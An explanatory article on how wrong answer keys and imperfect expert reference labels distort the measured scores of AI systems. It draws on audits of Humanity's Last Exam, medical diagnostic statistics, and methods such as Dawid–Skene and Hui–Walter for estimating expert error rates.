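
Let e be the share of attempts with a wrong key. Let g be the probability that a question with a wrong key passes the screening, and f the same probability for a question with a correct key. The share of wrong keys among the questions that pass is

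e × g / (e × g + (1 − e) × f).

Suppose that 3% of 70,000 attempts have wrong keys and all of these pass, while 16% of the others pass. That gives 2,100 questions with wrong keys and 10,864 with correct ones, close to the actual total of 13,000. Selection alone has raised the share of wrong keys from 3% to 16%. In practice, slightly fewer than all of the questions with wrong keys pass, because a model may make the same mistake as the author or guess the wrong answer in the key.

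As models improve, wrong answer keys account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. If 16% of an exam's keys are wrong and a model fails only 10% of the other questions, about two thirds of its apparent mistakes will be on questions with wrong keys. Auditors can therefore find wrong keys faster by starting with the questions that the best models fail, but the proportion of wrong keys among those questions will be much higher than in the exam as a whole.

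### What auditors found in Humanity's Last Exam

Before the release, the HLE organisers had students from top American universities solve 200 questions in full. They discussed any errors with the students and the people who wrote the questions until everyone agreed, used the results to remove or revise similar questions, then repeated the check on another 200. From this they estimate an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could easily be five percentage points higher or lower.

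In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse published a much higher figure for the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It had an AI system search the scientific literature for evidence on the text-only questions, and human experts reviewed a sample of 150. About 29% of the answers conflicted with published research, 51% were supported by it, and the rest depended on assumptions or opinion. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

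One of FutureHouse's examples is the question of which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The answer key gives oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, which decay in about a millisecond, and chemists predict that the element would be a solid at room temperature.

The HLE organisers replied with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement on about 18%. When a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. They argue that several reviewers are necessary because one may know of a decades-old paper that settles the matter. They also point out that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, and that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are not in the literature.

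The first point is a fair criticism of audits that use one reviewer per question. The last point counts against the exam as much as for it, because if only the contributor has seen the evidence, the answer key may well be right but nobody else can check it. Involving the author can also shift the result either way, since an author may correct a reviewer's misunderstanding or talk the reviewer out of a valid objection.

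Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Alibaba, then checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They combined reviews by outside experts with repeated attempts by AI models, and their own experts made the final decision. They confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One revised question described a patient with complete paralysis of a nerve that moves the eye. They corrected the location of the damage in the answer key from the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem, to the midbrain, where that nerve originates.

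More than 27% of the original keys may have been right, because Zhai and colleagues confirmed a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound. They also revised some questions whose only fault was in the explanation, which does not affect a model's score. On the text-only questions whose wording or key they changed, the accuracy of seven models rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. This rise is consistent with many original keys being wrong, but it is not independent proof, because AI models had suggested some of the repairs. If the experts sometimes accepted a model's wrong suggestion, similar models would gain points for making the same mistake.

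### Physicists check the questions that a model fails

The clearest evidence that errors are concentrated in the questions models fail comes from physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) took the 202 text-only physics questions in HLE and selected the 98 on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. Physicists, mostly from Yale, reviewed the questions in their own specialities.

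The physicists blamed the question or its key in 86 cases and the grading software in four. The model had made a real mistake in only eight. So even if every question they did not review was sound, 43% of the 202 questions were faulty. This figure is far above the organisers' 15.4%, partly because it covers only physics and treats a question as faulty if it omits any assumption that the answer depends on. After the physicists removed the faulty questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but a large rise was inevitable because they removed only questions that the model had failed.

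The physicists also saw the model's answers, and a fluent derivation may have persuaded some of them that a key was wrong. It would have been better to include some questions where the model's answer matched the key, without telling the reviewers which ones.

Ansari and colleagues reviewed all 50 questions in another benchmark, CMT-Benchmark, regardless of how the model had answered. Experts in condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids, had written the questions. The reviewers found faults in 30 of them and were able to repair 29.

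Many faults of this kind are gaps in the question. In CritPt, a third set of expert-written physics problems, one question asks for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. A physicist who always uses one convention may not notice the omission. Metrologists call this kind of ambiguity definitional uncertainty, and replacing the number in the answer key would not resolve it.

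### Using AI systems to find wrong keys

Auditors increasingly use AI models to decide which questions to recheck. The simplest method is to look for questions where nearly every model's answer differs from the answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for statistics exams, then compared the suspicious questions with the original exam materials. It confirmed two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in the two other exams checked this way. Other questions that almost every model failed were simply difficult, or depended on an image or an earlier question.

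Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, developed a more refined method using the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks. They model the probability that a model agrees with the key as

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, θ is the model's overall ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Very weak models agree with the key with probability c, and very strong ones with probability d. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. On a hard question with a correct key, stronger models agree with the key more often, so d = 1 fits better. If stronger models agree with the key less often, d = 0 fits better and the question needs checking.

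Another AI model judged that 95% of the 200 questions this method ranked as most suspicious had wrong labels, leaving aside those with no single best answer. It did so after summarising the opinions of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, both the method and the judge will mark a correct key as wrong. Land and Bikel did not trust the judge with GPQA Diamond, whose questions require specialist knowledge. Their method flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions they analysed, but no expert has decided whether those keys are wrong.

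*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three suspicious GPQA Diamond questions. There was independent evidence that the answer key was wrong for one. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong answer twice among its options. The paper stresses that models may agree with each other because they lack the same knowledge or misread a question in the same way.

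In November 2026, *From Small to Large* reported a larger audit of medical exam questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered each of 612 questions and then judged the answer key, without seeing other models' answers. A flag against the key stood only if a second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the key, also rejected it.

| Questions | Checked | Flags upheld |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve tested models failed, and at least eight chose the same answer | 94 | 59 |
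| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 |
| The remaining questions, including 60 that every model solved | 73 | 6 |

Even here, a flag seldom means that the key is plainly wrong. Of the 60 flags on questions where the leading models disagreed, the audit classed four as wrong keys, two as outdated, 15 as having another equally defensible answer, and 39 as ambiguous questions. Clinicians have not yet reviewed the flags, so they can be used to choose questions to recheck but not to estimate an error rate.

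Several partly corrected versions of HLE exist, including FutureHouse's vetted set and HLE-Verified, and the organisers plan a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. Scores on these versions are not directly comparable. GPQA Diamond probably has fewer wrong answer keys, because its creators selected questions on which experts agreed, but no one has published an expert audit of it on the scale of HLE-Verified.

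### Two committees for the same papers

Scientific reviewers judge a paper's merit, which is even less well defined than the answer to a physics problem. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice tested how far its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014, programme chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence split the reviewers into two committees and sent about a tenth of the submissions to both. Neither committee knew the other's decisions, and 166 papers received a decision from each.

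| | Committee B accepted | Committee B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee A accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee A rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. If they had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 64, so kappa is 0.33. They agreed mostly on rejections. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

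NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 23% of them, and again about half the list of accepted papers would have changed with different reviewers. The organisers concluded that accepting fewer papers would make the outcome more arbitrary.

These experiments measure *reproducibility*, because they give the same papers to different reviewers. They cannot measure accuracy, since neither committee's decision is a reference value for the other. The 101 papers that both committees rejected may include excellent work that both misunderstood. A disagreement also doesn't have to involve an error, because one committee may value originality and the other thorough experiments, and the conference has no exact rule for weighing them. If each paper did have one right decision, each of the 43 disagreements in 2014 would include one wrong decision, so at least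 13% of the 332 decisions would be wrong.

Cortes and Lawrence later compared the reviewers' scores with citations. Among the papers accepted in 2014, the scores had no correlation with citations seven years later, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, the accepted papers had been selected partly on these scores, so their scores varied less, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Citations also reflect fashion and the authors' fame, so they are a doubtful measure of whether a paper deserved acceptance.

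## What does a faulty expert reference do to the measured score of an AI system?

When an expert label is wrong, an AI system that gives the right answer loses a point, and a system that makes the same mistake as the expert gains one. Faulty labels can therefore make a system's score too low or too high. Which of these happens depends partly on how often the system and the experts are wrong about the same cases, so the experts' error rate alone is not enough to predict it.

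### When the errors are independent

When a system checks patients for a disease, its *sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy patients that it clears. The *prevalence* is the share of all patients who have the disease. Researchers who compare the system with an imperfect reference measure only its *apparent* sensitivity and specificity. In medicine, the gap between apparent and true performance is called gold standard bias, according to *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022).

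In an invented example, 2,000 of 20,000 patients have the disease, a prevalence of 10%. The system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. The experts who supply the reference labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. We assume for now that the system's errors and the experts' errors are *independent given the truth*. Among ill patients, the system is then as likely to err on those the experts mislabel as on those they label correctly, and the same holds among healthy patients.

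| | Experts label as ill | System flags, among these |
|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 1,800 | 1,710 |
| Healthy | 900 | 45 |
| **Total** | 2,700 | 1,755 |

The apparent sensitivity is 1,755 / 2,700, or 65%, although the true figure is 95%. Even a perfect system would score only 66.7%, because it would flag the 1,800 ill patients and correctly clear the other 900.

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the general formula. Let p be the prevalence, Se and Sp the system's sensitivity and specificity, and Se_r and Sp_r those of the reference. Then

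apparent sensitivity = [p × Se × Se_r + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp_r)] / [p × Se_r + (1 − p)(1 − Sp_r)].

The system's measured sensitivity is the share of patients whom both the experts and the system label as ill, divided by the share whom the experts label as ill.

Only the experts' false alarms distort the apparent sensitivity. If the experts never labelled a healthy patient as ill, it would be correct however many ill patients they missed. Missed patients instead lower the apparent specificity, because the system flags most of them and each flag counts as a false alarm. In the example, the apparent specificity falls only from 95% to 94.0%, because only 200 of the 17,300 patients whom the experts label as healthy are ill.

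The measured score depends heavily on prevalence. With the same system and the same experts, the apparent sensitivity would be 90% if half of the patients were ill, but 19% if only one in a hundred were. This is because even careful experts produce more false positive labels than correct ones when a disease is rare.

Subtil and colleagues show that, if the errors are independent, an imperfect reference never makes a system that does better than chance look better than it is. Researchers who know the reference's error rates can solve the formulas for the system's true performance. But they rarely know those rates, and if the errors are not independent, the same data are compatible with a range of values for true performance.

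A similar calculation applies to overall error rates. If a system is wrong on a share e of yes-or-no questions, the labels are wrong on a share q, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, the apparent error rate is

e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q.

With a true error rate of e = 6% and wrong labels on q = 1% of cases, this gives a measured error rate of 6.9%. One wrong label in a hundred therefore makes the measured error rate about 15% higher than the true one. *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* (Randall and Heisenberg, 2026) cites this result from earlier work. The relative increase is larger for better systems.

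Randall and Heisenberg also describe a system that looked much worse than it was. After the floods in Emilia-Romagna, Italy, in May 2023, annotators marked the flooded areas on satellite images but left out places hidden by cloud. A program that forecast flooding from rainfall and terrain predicted water under the clouds. Randall and Heisenberg believe these predictions were correct, but they were scored as false positives, and the program's precision against the labels was only 0.52. When they compared the program with the labels in large blocks instead of pixel by pixel, precision rose to 0.80. Comparing blocks also hides real mistakes at the edge of a flood, so 0.80 is not the program's true precision either.

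### When the system makes the experts' mistakes

Suppose a second system repeats the experts' answer for every patient. Its true sensitivity is 90% and its true specificity is 95%, the same as theirs. Measured against their labels, it scores 100% on both, which is higher than a perfect system would score.

Most real systems fall between independence and copying. Subtil and colleagues add a term to the formula for this. Let c₁ be the share of ill patients whom both the system and the experts flag, minus the share one would expect if their errors were independent (Se × Se_r). Let c₀ be the corresponding figure for healthy patients. The apparent sensitivity then rises by

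[p × c₁ + (1 − p) × c₀] / [p × Se_r + (1 − p)(1 − Sp_r)].

Suppose the first system, with its true sensitivity and specificity of 95%, misses only ill patients whom the experts also miss, and repeats all of the experts' false alarms. Then c₁ is 0.90 − 0.855 = 0.045 and c₀ is 0.05 − 0.0025 = 0.0475, so the extra term is 0.35. The apparent sensitivity rises from 65% to 100%, although the system is right just as often as before.

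An AI system is likely to share some of the experts' errors. Developers often train a system on labels from the same experts, or from others with the same habits, and NOISEBENCH showed in its experiment on news articles that a program can learn experts' systematic mistakes. The system and the expert may also both misread an image because it is blurred.

Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, tested whether images that are hard for AI are also hard for doctors. They trained five types of neural network to assign magnified photographs of skin lesions to eight diagnoses. All the networks misclassified the same 823 images. If their mistakes had been scattered at random, they would have shared no more than about three. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that every network had classified correctly.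 On the difficult images, 29.6% of their diagnoses matched the label, compared with 66.2% on the others.

Wrong labels probably explain little of this difference. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 of the difficult images, and 245 of these had been labelled by examining the tissue under a microscope. Poor image quality explains some of it, since the dermatologists had trouble with 18 images that were blurred or otherwise inadequate.

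The comparison somewhat exaggerates the overlap, because it contrasts images that every network misclassified with images that none misclassified. With eight possible diagnoses, a doctor and a network can also both be wrong but disagree, and the network's answer is then still marked wrong. In a yes-or-no task, they must give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so every shared error raises the system's score.

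Shared errors can also hide a system's unfairness to a group of people. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) discusses a program that selected American patients for extra care by predicting their health spending. It predicted spending well for every group, but Black patients had more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same risk score, because worse access to care had kept their spending down. Comparing predicted with actual spending could not reveal this problem. Similarly, the radiologists' knee grades understate painful disease more in Black patients, but a system that reproduced the grades perfectly would appear equally accurate for everyone.

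### How a ranking can reverse

The error in the measured score differs between systems because some follow the experts more closely than others. A uniform error would matter less to someone who only wants to know which of two systems is better. System A is the first system from the example, with independent errors. System B gives the experts' answer in 95% of cases and the opposite answer in the other 5%, chosen at random.

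| System | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (independent errors) | 95% | 95% | 65% | 94% |
| B (imitates the experts) | 86% | 90.5% | 95% | 95% |
| Perfect system | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 98.8% |

System A is better on both measures, but B has the higher apparent score on both, so a hospital that relied on the apparent scores would choose the wrong system.

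Independent errors do less harm to rankings. They shrink the sum of sensitivity and specificity, minus 1, by the same factor for every system, so they don't change a ranking by that sum, though they can change a ranking by sensitivity alone. A system with a true sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of only 80% would have an apparent sensitivity of 69%, higher than A's 65%, because its many false alarms include more of the cases that the experts wrongly labelled positive.

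With real labels, nobody can fill in the columns for true performance, but one can still check whether a ranking holds both on cases where the experts agree and on cases where they disagree. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 500 chest X-rays. For each of nine findings, it uses the majority view of five radiologists as the reference and scores three other radiologists and several AI models against it.

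Elangovan and colleagues assume that if a share p of experts would choose the majority answer on a case, another expert of the same kind will choose it with probability p. That expert's expected accuracy is therefore also p. When the five radiologists split three to two, p is about 0.6, and the three additional radiologists averaged 63% on such cases, compared with 95% where the five were unanimous. If p is 0.6 on each of 100 cases, an expert has almost no chance of matching the reference on at least 80 of them.

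This limits how high individual experts can score in practice, but it does not strictly limit AI systems. A model could learn to predict the majority view better than any one radiologist does, and so score above all of them. The following figures are F1 scores for "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, with Google's Gemini 3 as the model.

| Five reference radiologists | X-rays | Other radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 |
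|---|---|---|---|
| Split 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Split 4–1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Unanimous | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

The model appears slightly better than the radiologists on the contested X-rays and far worse on the clear ones. Its small lead depends on the measure used, since the radiologists had higher accuracy in all three groups. For an enlarged heart, the overall F1 score was 0.68 for the radiologists and 0.66 for the model, while on unanimous cases the scores were 0.70 and 0.35. The gap on unanimous cases is weak evidence, because only about six of those 162 X-rays were positive.

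The ranking of the models also changed. On average, the older Gemini 2.5 scored higher than Gemini 3 on the contested labels and lower on the unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement. This is good advice, but unanimous cases are also likely to be easier, and five radiologists can all give the same wrong label.

### One experiment scored against two references

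The choice of reference can also change a conclusion about whether AI helps people. In Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély's *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays from a public repository. Each student did the task twice, 28 days apart, once alone and once with an AI classifier. In the AI session, students answered first, then saw the classifier's answer and could change theirs. The classifier had learned from the repository's labels and matched them on 35 of the 50 images. The researchers chose the images to produce this mediocre agreement, so that students would have reasons both to trust and to doubt the classifier.

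The researchers scored the answers against the repository's labels and then against the grades of a new panel of one radiologist and two radiology trainees.

| Reference | Images | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
| New panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if AI help had no effect. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the gain is significant against the first reference but not the second.

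The new panel gave 23 of the 50 images a Kellgren–Lawrence grade of 1 (doubtful), and the main analysis excluded them. Of the remaining 27 images, 21 were positive. Answering "osteoarthritis" every time would score 77.8% on these, so the higher accuracy in the second row does not mean that the students read the X-rays well.

Most of the apparent benefit came from the doubtful images, for which the panel could not say what the right answer was. Students who saw the AI's answers for these images changed 116 answers from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong, as judged by the repository's labels. For the other 27 images, they changed 68 from wrong to right and 33 from right to wrong.

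Leaving out images explains more of the change than relabelling does. On the 27 clear images, the gain was not significant even with the repository's own labels (p = 0.087). But relabelling also matters, because the gain was still not significant when the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the doubtful ones as either healthy (p = 0.841) or diseased (p = 0.271).

The AI may still have helped. It raised the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 23% under the repository's labels and 16% under the panel's. The second estimate is less certain because it is based on fewer images, and its confidence interval runs from a 7% fall to a 45% rise, though a second statistical test found the gain significant. The two estimates are compatible but would lead to different headline conclusions.

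The AI agreed with the repository on 61% of the images where the panel and the repository differed, and on 82% of the rest. These figures do not support the idea that the AI had simply learned the repository's mistakes. The experiment cannot show whether such systems tend to share the errors of their training labels, because the researchers determined the AI's errors by choosing the images.

The panel is not clearly the better reference either. Before its three members discussed the images, their agreement on the five grades was low (kappa = 0.181). They also gave higher grades on average than the repository, which may reflect a stricter habit rather than better judgement. Baltay and colleagues named the panel's grades the "Platinum Standard", but describe them as "a competing expert reference, not a demonstrated improvement". They conclude only that the result was unstable across two sets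 of expert labels. The answer to a side question about personality also depended on the labels. More extraverted students did significantly worse against the repository's labels, but against the panel's labels the association changed direction and was no longer significant.

### Why rechecking only the disagreements is not enough

The organisers of CAMELYON and some developers of eye software rechecked only the cases on which the system and the experts disagreed, a method medical statisticians call *discrepant analysis*. It takes much less work than rechecking every case, but it misses errors that the system and the experts share, and the output of the system being tested influences which labels change. Subtil and colleagues report that critics consider the method inherently biased and that the US Food and Drug Administration calls it inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity.

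The harm from a faulty reference depends on how much its errors overlap with the system's. Suppose a perfect judge settles every disagreement in the example of systems A and B.

| System | True sensitivity | Apparent, before the review | Apparent, after the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (independent errors) | 95% | 65% | 95.6% |
| B (imitates the experts) | 86% | 95% | 96.6% |

For A, the review works very well. The only mistakes left are the few that A and the experts made on the same patients. This fits with Subtil and colleagues' finding that discrepant analysis is the best of the methods they compared in some situations. For B, the review takes the score further from the truth, and B still ranks above A. The judge never sees the 190 ill patients that B and the experts both missed or the 855 false alarms they both raised.

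A recent audit of blood-cell images shows how many errors such a review can leave behind. In *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling*, Gitau, Paulson and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort white blood cells into 13 types for a public competition. Blood specialists at a Norwegian hospital then reviewed all 1,789 training and validation images on which the model and the label differed. They also reviewed 1,954 training images on which the two agreed.

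| | Images reviewed | Label wrong | Model wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and label differed | 1,789 | 54.5% | 34.9% | 10.6% |
| Model and label agreed | 1,954 | 8.0% | – | 6.4% |

Correcting only the first group would raise the model's score by 975 images without deducting any points. The second group shows that the model had also earned points by repeating wrong labels, which is unsurprising because it had learned from those same training images.

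The 8.0% is not an estimate for all agreeing images, because Gitau and colleagues sampled them by cell type and the rate varied widely between types. Among images labelled as plasma cells, for example, it was 25.5%. Even a much lower rate would matter, because the model agreed with the label on roughly 31,500 of the 33,000 training images. If 2.6% of those labels were wrong, they would outnumber the 803 wrong labels that the specialists found among the training images where the model and label differed.

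The remedy is to also review a random sample of the cases where the system and the experts agree, and to apply the error rate found there to all such cases. Suppose that they agree on 9,000 of 10,000 yes-or-no cases, and that a review finds the system right on 500 of the other 1,000. Correcting only those would raise its accuracy from 90% to 95%. If 4% of the sampled agreeing cases then turn out to have the wrong label, the system was also wrong on about 360 of the 9,000, and the better estimate is 91.4%. This estimate still depends on the reviewers' judgement.

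### Scoring against several plausible labels

Correcting labels assumes that a review can find the right answer. When an image does not settle the diagnosis, evaluators can instead accept several labels as plausible and calculate how much the score depends on which one they use. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) presents such a method for photographs of skin conditions. Each dermatologist chose from 419 possible conditions and could list several for a patient in order of likelihood.

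Earlier work combined these lists into one label. A condition gets 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on, and the condition with the most points becomes the reference. Suppose one dermatologist lists melanoma first and a mole second, another lists them in the reverse order, and a third lists only melanoma. Melanoma gets 2.5 points (62.5% of the total) and the mole gets 1.5 (37.5%). The usual method records only "melanoma" and discards the mole and both percentages.

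Stutz and colleagues treat these percentages as an uncertain estimate. One version of their method randomly draws many sets of percentages scattered around the estimate and records which condition comes first in each. A *reliability* setting, which reflects trust in the dermatologists, controls how widely the draws scatter. For the three dermatologists above, melanoma comes first in 71% of draws when the setting is 4 and in about 95% when it is 40. A system that answers "melanoma" therefore scores 0.71 or about 0.95 of a point, and one that answers "mole" scores 0.29 or about 0.05. The average over all cases is the *uncertainty-adjusted accuracy*. Each draw also gives a score for the whole test set, so the researchers can report a distribution of scores instead of a single number.

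A single reference label can hide a difference between models that may matter to a patient. In one real case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between melanoma and a haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. One model's three suggestions included the haemangioma but not melanoma, and another's included both. A single reference label of "haemangioma" would have given both models full marks. When the dermatologists' lists of diagnoses were modelled in one way, the first model scored 0.70 out of 1 and the second scored 1. Under another way of modelling them, the scores were 0.52 and 0.99.

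In at least a quarter of the cases, the leading diagnosis was clearly uncertain. At a medium reliability setting, a model's accuracy varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. Accuracy measured against the single label was usually higher than the adjusted accuracy. Stutz and colleagues also tried a stricter score that required a model's top two or three conditions to match the experts' top two or three. Scores then fell sharply, and the ranking of the models changed.

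The method has no rule for choosing the reliability setting, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of settings. They also discussed some of the most uncertain cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images rather than to mistakes, so adding annotators would not resolve it.

The draws reflect only the disagreement the dermatologists express, and the model treats their judgments as independent. If all six mistake a melanoma for a mole, nearly every draw will put the mole first. The method will then produce a narrow range of scores, all based on the wrong diagnosis.

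## Can experts' error rates be estimated when the truth is unknown?

The formulas that correct a system's score for faulty labels require the experts' sensitivity and specificity. Measuring these directly takes cases with known answers, which most projects lack. Since the 1970s, statisticians have instead estimated them from the labels alone, using how often each expert agrees with each of the others. These methods work well when experts err independently, but the estimated error rates are usually too low when several experts make the same mistake for the same reason. The labels may contain no sign of this problem.

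### A hidden class and a table of errors

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method to handle errors in patient records. They assume that every item has one unobserved true class and that every expert has a fixed table of error probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, the table contains only the expert's sensitivity and specificity. With more classes, it has a separate entry for each confusion, such as how often a pathologist calls atypia benign. It is therefore more informative than the single quality rating CrowdTruth gives each worker.

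Let p_k be the share of items whose true class is k, and let e_j(k, l) be the probability that expert j answers l when the true class is k. If the experts err independently given the truth, the probability of all the labels together, called the *likelihood*, is

L = ∏_i Σ_k p_k ∏_j e_j(k, x_ij),

where x_ij is expert j's label for item i. For each item, one takes every class it could belong to, multiplies that class's share by the probability of each expert's answer, and adds up the results. Multiplying these sums over all the items gives L. The best estimates are the values of p and e that make L as large as possible.

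Estimating experts' error rates looks circular because we would need the true classes to count each expert's errors, and we would use the error rates to work out the probable classes. The *EM algorithm* starts from a guess and alternates between these two steps. Suppose that experts A, B and C each judge whether each of 20 slides contains cancer.

| A | B | C | Slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
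| Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | No | 2 |
| No | No | Yes | 2 |
| No | No | No | 5 |

If we take the majority answer as a first guess at the truth, ten slides are positive and ten are negative. A differs from the majority on one slide in each group, while B and C each differ on two slides in each group. A's sensitivity and specificity are then both 90%, and those of B and C are 80%.

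The next step uses these rates to reconsider each slide. On one slide, A said yes and the other two said no. The two possibilities have these weights:

- cancer: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.018
- no cancer: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032

The probability of cancer is 0.018 / 0.050, or 36%. That completes one round. In the next, the slide counts as 0.36 of a positive and 0.64 of a negative when the algorithm recalculates the error rates. Its probability of cancer rises to 45%, then 49%, then 52%, and eventually settles at 72%. A has now outweighed the majority, because A agrees with each colleague on 14 slides while B and C agree with each other on only 12. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". (With only 20 slides, the estimates would be very uncertain.)

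When two experts agree and a third disagrees, a majority vote always gives the pair's answer, even if the third expert is more reliable. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) therefore recommends the Dawid–Skene model when annotators have different patterns of error.

### Counting the unknowns

The labels must contain enough information to determine the error rates, a property that statisticians call *identifiability*. A first check is to compare the number of independent quantities in the data with the number of unknowns. Two experts answering yes or no can produce four combinations of answers, but only three of the shares are independent because all four add up to 1. Three are too few to determine the five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities.

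The two pathologists both reported a metastasis on 20 of 100 slides and both reported none on 65. A alone reported one on 5 slides, and B alone on 10. If A is always right, the prevalence is 25%, and B has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 87%. If B is always right, the prevalence is 30%, and A has a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 93%. Both descriptions fit these counts exactly, as do countless others in between.

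| Experts | Populations | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Three experts provide just enough information, and four leave six spare frequencies for checking the model. Two are too few, however many classes there are. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) nevertheless applies the Dawid–Skene model to the labels of two AI classifiers. To make up for the missing information, it starts from 400 human-labelled examples and assumes in advance that the classifiers are more often right than wrong. Its estimates therefore depend on those examples and that assumption as well as on the classifiers' labels.

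Even with enough frequencies, there is always a second solution that fits the labels equally well, in which "yes" and "no" are swapped in the hidden class and every expert is usually wrong. To choose between the two, we have to assume that the experts do better than chance. This is reasonable for trained people, but we cannot derive it from the labels.

### Two experts and two populations

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate error rates with only two experts or tests. The method applies both tests to two populations with different prevalences, and assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. Each population provides three frequencies, so there are six frequencies to estimate six unknowns: two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities. The second population helps because most disagreements come from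 false alarms when a disease is rare and from missed cases when it is common.

Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test.

| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

Hui and Walter estimate that 2.7% of the people in the school district and 71.7% of those in the sanatorium had tuberculosis. For the Mantoux test, they estimate a false positive rate of 0.7% and a false negative rate of 3.4%. The figures for the Tine test are 1.6% and 3.1%. As a check, the expected number of people in the school district with two positive results is

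555 × (0.0268 × 0.9661 × 0.9688 + 0.9732 × 0.0067 × 0.0159) = 14,

which matches the table.

Hui and Walter also compared their estimated false negative rates with results from 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory had confirmed by growing the bacteria. Mantoux missed 3.0% of these patients and Tine missed 3.3%, close to the model's estimates. The comparison does not test the false positive rates, where shared errors seem most likely. Hui and Walter write that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But Mantoux and Tine both look for a skin reaction, so someone whose skin reacts for another reason may test positive on both.

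The assumption of constant error rates is also doubtful for human experts. A doctor who looks for tuberculosis in both a school and a sanatorium may miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms in the sanatorium, because the doctor expects to find the disease there and the cases are more advanced.

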